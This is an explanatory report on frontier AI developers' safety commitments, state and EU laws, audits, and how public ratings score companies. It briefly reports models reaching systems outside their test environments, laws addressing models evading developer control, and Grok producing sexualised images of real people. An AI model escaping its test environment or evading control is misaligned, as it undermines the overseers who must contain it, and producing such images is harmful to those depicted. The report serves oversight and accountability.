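# Public ratings of AI developers' compliance with safety commitments and the costs of failed audits

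## What AI developers have promised and who checks it

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made public promises, called safety commitments, about how they will test these models, protect them from theft and limit their use. The first commitments were voluntary. Some now have the force of law in the European Union and California, and the main duties under similar laws in New York and Illinois begin in 2027 and 2028.

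Outsiders check whether the companies keep their commitments. Nonprofits grade them publicly, technical groups run their own tests on the models, auditors examine internal records, and regulators can investigate. Auditing is the least settled of these. Illinois has passed the first US law requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, but the requirement doesn't start until January 2028.

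Most of this checking starts from two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk from its models. It usually names some dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets out the protections the company will add once a model has them. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports the developer's own safety tests and their results. It contains much of the public evidence on whether the developer kept the promises in its framework.

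### The commitments in date order

In the table, a "large developer" is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. All three US state laws use these thresholds.

| Date | Commitment | Who it covers | What it asks of them | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven US companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Eight promises, including testing before release, security for unreleased models and public reports on what models can and cannot do | Voluntary |
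| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at first, from several continents | Publish a safety framework, define intolerable risk, and stop if the company cannot keep a model below that level | Voluntary |
| In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties for the most capable models | For the most capable models: evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Law |
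| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Developers that choose to sign | Follow detailed steps for meeting the Act's duties, including a safety framework | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty |
| Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents | Law |
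| Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports and registration with the state | Law |
| Signed July 2026; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Law |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of controls and audits | Voluntary |

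The eight promises of 2023 vary a lot in how easy they are to check. It is easy to tell whether a company has kept its promise to publish a report on a new model's abilities and limits, but much harder to judge whether it has done enough of the research it promised on the risks AI poses to society. The companies also limited the promises about particular models to future models more powerful than any then on the market.

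The Seoul commitments were easier for outsiders to check because the signatories agreed to publish their frameworks by the next international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the Seoul meeting, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others followed around the deadline. The boldest Seoul promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not bring the model's risks below the limit it had set.

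The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties, and the voluntary Code of Practice describes one accepted way to meet them. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act. Much of the paperwork goes to the European Commission's AI Office and not to the public, which makes it harder for outsiders to score companies.

### What the state laws turned into duties

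California's SB 53 made the voluntary framework compulsory. The text is available in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the opening findings, the legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but judged that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Many common worries about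 AI, such as biased decisions or harm to a single child, fall outside this definition. A public rating can cover them, but an audit of compliance with the state laws mostly will not.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased models, and the risks from using its own models inside the company. Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report with each new model, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A system card can serve as this report.

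The legislature left each company to describe its own approach, including its thresholds, and required the company to follow it. Two developers could therefore comply fully while offering very different levels of protection, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anyone scoring compliance needs to keep the old versions and decide whether to grade the framework itself or how well the company followed it.

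New York took longer to finalize its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then a heavily negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds and much of its wording. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication, so the state's regulators may be able to check more in the future.

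Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. Companies in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York, as Latham & Watkins point out, only require a company to describe how it uses outside parties to assess risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. This should also help anyone who compares companies.

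California has since started to regulate AI auditors, though its new laws don't require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. As written, AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential for auditors. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

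All of these US duties rest on state law, which Congress could still override. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

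### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest commitment is voluntary again. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term the president now prefers for AI. Five of the companies develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, is best known for the chips that train them. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to put in place:

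1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". (Alignment here means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend.) The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the authority to make sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
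3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Infosecurity Magazine links the clause about hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

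Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The accord creates no new legal requirements, but the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

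Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers requires publication of the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee. A rating organisation could check whether a company has formed the committee and hired someone independent, if the company discloses this. It could not easily check the most important part, whether the controls work.

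### Who does the checking, and what they can see

The four kinds of check establish different things. Suppose, for example, that a developer promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it.

A rater, often a nonprofit or a university group, would look for the promise in the framework and the test results in the system card, then publish a score or grade. Because raters work mainly from public evidence, ratings are fairly cheap to produce and can cover many companies at once, but a company that writes good policies and ignores them can still score well. The state laws add to the public evidence, but developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests in California and Illinois. A rating has no legal effect of its own,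 so any effect it has comes through the company's reputation.

Outside testers examine the model itself rather than the developer's documents. Groups such as METR, a nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute would give the model their own biology tasks and see how much it helps. Sometimes they have the same access as any customer, and sometimes the developer gives them early or deeper access. Their tests produce a result to compare with the developer's own figure. But the result provides little evidence about whether the company followed its procedures, because the developer could have tested exactly as it promised and still missed something that an outsider finds in a week.

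Someone has to see the company's records to learn whether the tests came before the release. In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public information examines whether the developer meets a stated standard or its own framework. The auditor could read the test logs, compare their dates with the release date and question the staff who ran the tests. The auditor then produces a report, and the contract or law behind the audit determines what happens next. In Illinois, a redacted copy will go to the public and the state. Audits can be hard to distinguish from outside testing in practice, and the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" does not specify how much access either should have.

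Only a public authority can decide that the developer may have broken the law and act on it. In the example, the European Commission or a state attorney general could do this and seek penalties. Authorities also receive confidential material that raters never see, including incident reports and summaries of risks from models in internal use, but they may share little of it. California's first yearly report on safety incidents is due from January 2027, and the law requires the state to anonymise and aggregate the data, so readers will probably not learn which company had which incident.

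### Two meanings of a "failed audit"

People use the phrase "failed audit" for two quite different events. Imagine that the auditor in the example reads the logs and discovers that the developer released one model nine days before its biological-weapons tests were finished. The auditor reports this as a serious departure from the framework. This is an adverse finding: the auditor concludes that the developer departed from the standard in a way that matters. The developer has failed the audit, but the audit itself has worked. Most of the cost lands on the developer, which has to fix its process, explain itself to customers and investors, and possibly pay a fine. (An adverse finding can also be mistaken, in which case the developer pays for the auditor's error.)

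Under the Illinois law, auditors must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" and, separately, any "material deviations" from the law's requirements. The Act defines neither phrase, so a report could list a material deviation and still conclude that the developer substantially complied.

An auditor might sign off on a developer's biology tests without opening the logs, because the company's summary lists the tests as complete. This is a wrong pass, an audit that clears a developer it should not have cleared. The mistake may go unnoticed for years while the developer benefits from the clean report. If the model then helps someone carry out an attack, the victims suffer most, but customers and insurers who trusted the report are also harmed. The auditor shares in the losses only if someone can hold it responsible.

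Reducing one of these two failures can also worsen the other. The more an adverse finding harms a developer, the more reason the developer has to look for a lenient auditor, and lenient auditors pass developers that should fail. Heavy liability for wrong passes encourages auditors to report every small departure or refuse the work.

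## Scoring published policies against a checklist

Raters rely on public documents, so most of their work is deciding what a promise requires and what published evidence would show that the company kept it. Two teams have published their scoring in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked sixteen companies against the eight promises of 2023. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

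Wang and colleagues scored whether companies had shown that they kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues compared the promises themselves with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer could follow its framework fully and still get 20% from SaferAI, because the framework contains so little of what a nuclear operator would have to write down.

### From a promise to a number

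One sentence in the White House document shows why scoring takes several steps. The companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and in the same sentence to advancing safety research and privacy and to protecting children. Nobody could give a single yes or no to all of that. Wang and colleagues handled it like this:

1. Split the promise into indicators. They made four from this sentence, for trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children, and kept the original wording of each.
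2. Define a yes. A company earned the first of these points only if it named a trust and safety team and showed that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks.
3. Fix what evidence counts. They accepted only material that the company had deliberately published, which ruled out leaks, news reports and outside analysis.
4. Set a cut-off date. Theirs was December 31, 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.
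5. Score. Google got the trust and safety point because its team reviews products before launch. OpenAI did not, because the scorers found a safety committee but no mention of a trust and safety team.
6. Weight the indicators and add them up. Every indicator counted equally, so this one was worth one thirtieth of the total, or 3.3 percentage points.

A rater should also show each company its draft score and let it respond. Neither team describes doing this; both describe only an internal review after the first scores. Companies could have helped the raters find documents, since Wang and colleagues complain that companies often remove them from their websites or bury them several layers deep. An earlier review of the same promises, by Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review in 2024, relied instead on what the companies said when asked. Six of the seven original signatories replied.

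Scorers also need to check companies' replies. Meta has publicly claimed that publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits fulfilled the promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues gave Meta no credit for this because they counted only information that was not already public. A reply is more useful when it supplies a document the scorers missed than when it offers only an assurance.

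A score can also become outdated if a developer changes its policy after the cut-off date. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the score applies to a policy the company no longer uses.

### The White House promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, two to seven per promise, which made 480 scores across the sixteen companies. They gathered each company's main documents by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for more. Two team members scored every indicator separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

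The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous because about half of the final scores were yeses, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers had to discuss the remaining quarter, partly because the promises were so vague. Since one changed answer moves a company's score by 3.3 points, small gaps between companies don't mean much.

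Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI had the top score of 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. In the results section they put Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI, but Anthropic's individual scores in the appendix add up to 24 points, or 80%. It is worth adding up the indicators again before using a rating like this.

Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators. The proposed explanation is that it had less time. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first companies, and had about five months before the cut-off, while all the others had at least fifteen. That probably accounts for some of the gap. For example, Apple had said it would label AI-generated images but had not yet shown that it was doing so. Apple lost other points for reasons that have little to do with time. It described its red-teaming, which means testing models by trying to provoke bad behaviour,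 but did not say which risks the tests covered.

Timing also poorly explains the gap between the two earlier groups. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better, since the White House had asked for much the same promises from OpenAI, which trains frontier models, and Palantir, which mostly does not train them.

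Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places. Membership could earn a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Those two points account for less than 7 of the 35 percentage points by which the members' average exceeded that of the other companies.

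Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's protections. Wang and colleagues used three indicators: whether the company kept the weights in a secure environment, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two out of three, and only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

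Companies also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34%, with eight scoring zero. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they would want to do anyway to sell them. All sixteen also got the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to the same government-backed consortium. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the scorers wanted an initiative that covered the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, and they judged that OpenAI's covered only capabilities. These three indicators may reflect the promises accurately, but they can't help anyone compare the companies, because every company got the same score on each.

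### Twelve safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments left developers a lot of freedom over what to put in a framework, so a checklist built only from those commitments would have been easy to pass. Stelling and colleagues instead took their 65 criteria from earlier work by Campos and colleagues on risk management in high-risk industries, then read the frameworks available in October 2025. Campos, the lead author of the earlier work, is also one of SaferAI's four.

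Each criterion received one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One criterion, for instance, is that the framework describes, at least in words, the most risk the company will accept in each area. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for deliberate misuse, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no limit for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either the risk or the harm.

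Developers lost points for hedged language, such as "we may consider" instead of "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only said it might do.

SaferAI's criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, followed with 24%, then Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

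Stelling and colleagues also calculated what they call the peer ceiling. They took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combined these into an imaginary company that had copied every rival's best practice. It would score 54%. (In the first version of the paper, Anthropic had 35% and the ceiling was 52%.)

| Dimension | What it covers | Best company | Median | Peer ceiling |
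|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and working out how they could cause harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the acceptable level of risk and turning it into measurable thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and checks that they keep working | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who audits | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
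| Overall | | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling, which is the score of an imaginary company that combines the best of its peers' published policies, is the most useful number in the study because it separates two reasons for a low score. On governance, the median company scores 55 points below the ceiling. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for a long time. On risk analysis, the ceiling itself is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet.

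Some gaps are common across the industry. No company scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk it doesn't already track. None stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both the likelihood and severity of harm. The median score on measures against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. G42 and Anthropic scored well on outside audits, at 90% and 75%, but Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures.

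The ceiling may be a little too high, because a commitment that works for one company may not suit another, and some commitments are easy to publish when nobody is pressing the company to carry them out. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies with the most capable models.

Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and expected low scores from such a young field, so a score of 34% also shouldn't be read like a school grade. They defend the high bar by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may come to rely on frameworks as they do on risk management in other dangerous industries. That seems a good reason to use the criteria to find gaps, but they are a weak basis for telling the public that a company has failed, since no one had promised to meet them.

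### Yes or no, or a scale

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no indicators because narrow questions leave less room for opinion. They admit that this loses information, but point out that others can combine the published answers in more complicated ways.

Allowing only two scores loses detail, as the indicator on reporting a model's limitations shows. Google got the point for a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere got it for listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI didn't get it, although its system card discussed a number of safety problems, because the scorers found no comprehensive description of the model's limitations. OpenAI is unlikely to have disclosed less than Cohere, but a small difference in how strictly the scorers read each document could change the score by a full point.

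Yes-or-no scoring can also hide weak practices that technically comply. The companies had promised bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the ratings site AI Lab Watch, argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the promise was worded so loosely that a bounty could exclude many problems with the models and still arguably comply. In 2024, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

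Transformer also reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on both bug-bounty indicators, citing the company's 2023 announcement and describing the programme as covering model issues. Both accounts can be right only if the programme changed later in 2024. Readers can see conflicts like this because Wang and colleagues published the justifications for their scores.

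SaferAI's seven levels allow partial credit, so a bounty with big exclusions could get 25% or 50%. Stelling and colleagues put more levels near the ends of the scale because they thought distinguishing nothing from almost nothing was more important than making fine distinctions in the middle. Having more levels also requires more judgement. The team describes 25% as "partially addressed" and 50% as "moderately addressed", and concedes that reasonable people could disagree about which fits. Two researchers produced the first scores, two others reviewed them all, and the team published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. These steps are probably the best available defence of the scores, though few readers will check much of the published text.

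A sensible compromise is to use yes or no for things that either exist or don't, such as a published framework, and a scale for how thoroughly a company does something.

### When a company says nothing

In both studies, a company that discloses nothing about a commitment scores the same as one that fails to meet it. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever their search did not find enough evidence, whatever the reason, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose this scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Yet only one of the eight White House promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

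Wang and colleagues give two main reasons for scoring companies on what they publish. First, the companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency, so the public can fairly expect evidence. Second, each company decides what to publish and so controls its own score, which makes comparisons fairer than relying on what leaks or journalists happen to reveal.

They recognise that security is a harder case, since too much detail could help a thief. They argue that companies could still disclose more, because at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights. This is convincing for whether a protection exists, since announcing an insider-threat programme gives little away. It is less convincing for how the protection works, because a rater who demanded that much detail would be rewarding companies for bad security. The 17% average is best read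 as a measure of how much companies disclose about protecting their models, not how well they protect them.

Raters can reduce this problem by reporting the different kinds of zero separately. Of Apple's 26 zeros, for example, 14 carry a note that the scorers found no relevant evidence. In the other 12 cases, they found something but judged it inadequate, such as a bug bounty that covered Apple's computing system but not its AI. Those 12 are stronger evidence of a shortfall, because some of the 14 might disappear if Apple answered some questions.

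SaferAI's rule was stricter in one way, counting a practice only if it appeared in the framework itself. Anthropic had published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list, but Stelling and colleagues did not count it. They argue that old research may describe an experiment the company has since dropped, whereas a framework is a formal and continuing commitment. They also accept that detailed public commitments could expose a company to legal liability, which they consider appropriate.

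### Promises on paper

SaferAI used to score everything companies published. It narrowed its 2025 study to frameworks partly because large developers publish far more than small ones and system cards vary so much, even between models from the same company. This made the comparison of policies fairer, but the score became a less direct measure of what companies do.

In SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit about how its models could cause harm and how it would monitor them after release. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel also rated Google DeepMind higher. Someone using these ratings to choose between the two companies would need to know that SaferAI looked only at the wording of their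 frameworks.

Breaking a commitment did not lower a company's score either. xAI got 75% for its commitments to tell the public about its risk assessments, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a system card, despite having committed to share its test results. They add that scoring frameworks at face value could equally penalize a company with good internal practices but a thin document, and that outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without an independent audit.

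A commitment may achieve little even if the company keeps it. A framework can earn points for setting a threshold for dangerous abilities even if the threshold is too high to catch anything in time, or for outside audits even if the company picks auditors who lack expertise or independence. SaferAI's criteria mostly measure whether a company has made a commitment and how clearly it has stated it.

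Wang and colleagues' scores came somewhat closer to measuring practice, because many of the points depended on things companies had already done, such as publishing test results. But the scores still relied on the companies' own descriptions. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A scorer could read about those tests in a system card without learning that staff had rushed them.

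### How much each promise counts

Every total depends on weighting, even if the rater thinks there isn't any. Suppose a company made two promises, and the rater splits one into six indicators, all of which the company meets, and the other into two, neither of which it meets. The company scores 75% if every indicator counts equally and 50% if every promise does.

- Counting by indicator, the company meets 6 of 8 and scores 75%.
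- Counting by promise, it gets 100% on one and 0% on the other, and scores 50%.

Nothing about the company has changed. In the first calculation, the promise with six indicators counts three times as much as the other, perhaps only because the paragraph stating it is longer.

In Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House promises, promises with more indicators count for more of the total. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while protecting model weights has three (10%) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two (7%). A company could ignore the security of its model weights and still score 90%. Averaging the eight promises equally, using the published scores, would lower Cohere from 43% to 35% and raise OpenAI from 83% to 85%. Cohere's score would fall because it earned most of its points on two promises.

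Promises that don't apply to a company create another weighting problem. One of the two promises on which Cohere scored well was to mark AI-generated audio and images. Cohere's main models produce neither, so Wang and colleagues gave it all four points by default. They did the same for several other companies, which is largely why this promise had the highest average score, 92%. Scorers could instead leave out indicators that don't apply and divide by the points still available. Anthropic, which also got these four points by default, would then have 20 out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%.

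Raters have to apply the same rule throughout, whichever one they pick. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks, three points, for protecting model weights because it isn't a frontier developer, but in the main results they list it among the eleven companies that scored zero. Palantir's overall score is 47% with those points and 37% without them, and counting them would raise the average for this promise from 17% to 23%.

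SaferAI chose its weights openly, but the ranking still depends on them. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Without governance, G42 would fall from third to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high governance score deserves a closer look than most. They have published the passages and reasoning behind that score.

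## Grading companies with a panel of experts

A rater can ask experts to grade companies on the evidence instead of fixing weights in advance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, does this in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

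The ranking of the top four companies holds up well when checked. The letter grades are less reliable, because two of the three Fs seem to depend on how the Institute rounds its scores.

### How the Institute makes the Index

The Institute's staff choose the questions and collect the evidence, and the reviewers do all the grading. For this edition the staff used 37 indicators in six domains, 35 of them carried over from the previous edition. The two new ones cover serious safety incidents and military use of AI. They chose companies based on a public leaderboard of model performance and on who was still investing in frontier models. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and added the French company Mistral for the first time.

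They collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from system cards, policies, research papers, test results and news reports. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules and the terms on which outsiders test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous survey.

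The reviewers then received grading sheets with the evidence for each company on every indicator. Six of the seven are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers gave each company one letter grade for each domain rather than grading each indicator, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

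Reviewers worked from a short description of each letter grade. In Risk Assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments of uneven quality, little outside input, and serious harms mostly under control. Because this description covers both how well a company tests its models and how well it controls harm, reviewers had to decide for themselves how to grade a company that tests well but controls harm badly. The descriptions set a fixed standard rather than a curve, so every company could fail.

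### The 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
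| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

Risk Assessment covers the tests that companies ran on their flagship models. Current Harms combines results on public safety tests with real incidents. xAI failed it largely because its Grok model had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Existential Safety covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Governance covers company structure and whistleblowing. Information Sharing includes disclosures about models, participation in voluntary schemes and the company's position on regulation.

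The Institute's publications are inconsistent in a few places. In the key findings on its web page and in its two-page summary, the Institute writes that no company exceeds C- in Existential Safety. That is true, but it suggests that some company got a C-, when the top grade in the table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. The web page also has a scale with only five letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, while the summary and the full report use the scale with pluses and minuses that the grades require. In the results chapter of the full report, OpenAI has a C+ overall, but the table beside it gives a C.

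Press reports can introduce errors. The AFP story carried by NDTV swapped two companies' ranks, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

### Working out the overall score

According to its full report, the Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. On the US grade-point scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, a B 3.0, a C+ 2.3, a D- 0.7 and an F 0.

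Anthropic's six printed grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. OpenAI's grades average 2.10, compared with a published 2.28. The published score is higher than the average of the printed grades for all nine companies.

| Company | Average of the six printed grades | Published score | Published grade | Nearest grade to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
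| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

The Institute probably rounds down. A domain average of 2.6, which lies between a C+ (2.3) and a B- (2.7), would appear in the table as a C+. The Institute doesn't state this rule, but all nine overall grades follow it. Rounding to the nearest grade can't explain the figures, because even the highest domain averages it allows would give Meta an overall score of 1.26, not 1.32.

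If the Institute does round down, the printed grades imply an overall score for Anthropic from 2.55 to just under 2.90. Its published score of 2.66 is in that range, and the other eight companies' scores are also consistent with rounding down. Rounding to the nearest grade instead would give Anthropic a B- and leave Mistral as the only company to fail. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because of 0.02 points.

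Readers can't work out the domain averages, the number of reviewers who graded each domain or how much those reviewers disagreed from the printed grades. They can't always work out the companies' ranking either. Alibaba Cloud's printed grades are better than Z.ai's, but Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead.

### Credit for disclosure

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that care more about safety may be more willing to answer, and their answers may have helped them by giving reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have had. Answering also counted directly, because one of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether the company completed the survey. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, that indicator could be worth almost 0.07 points of the overall score, several times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud.

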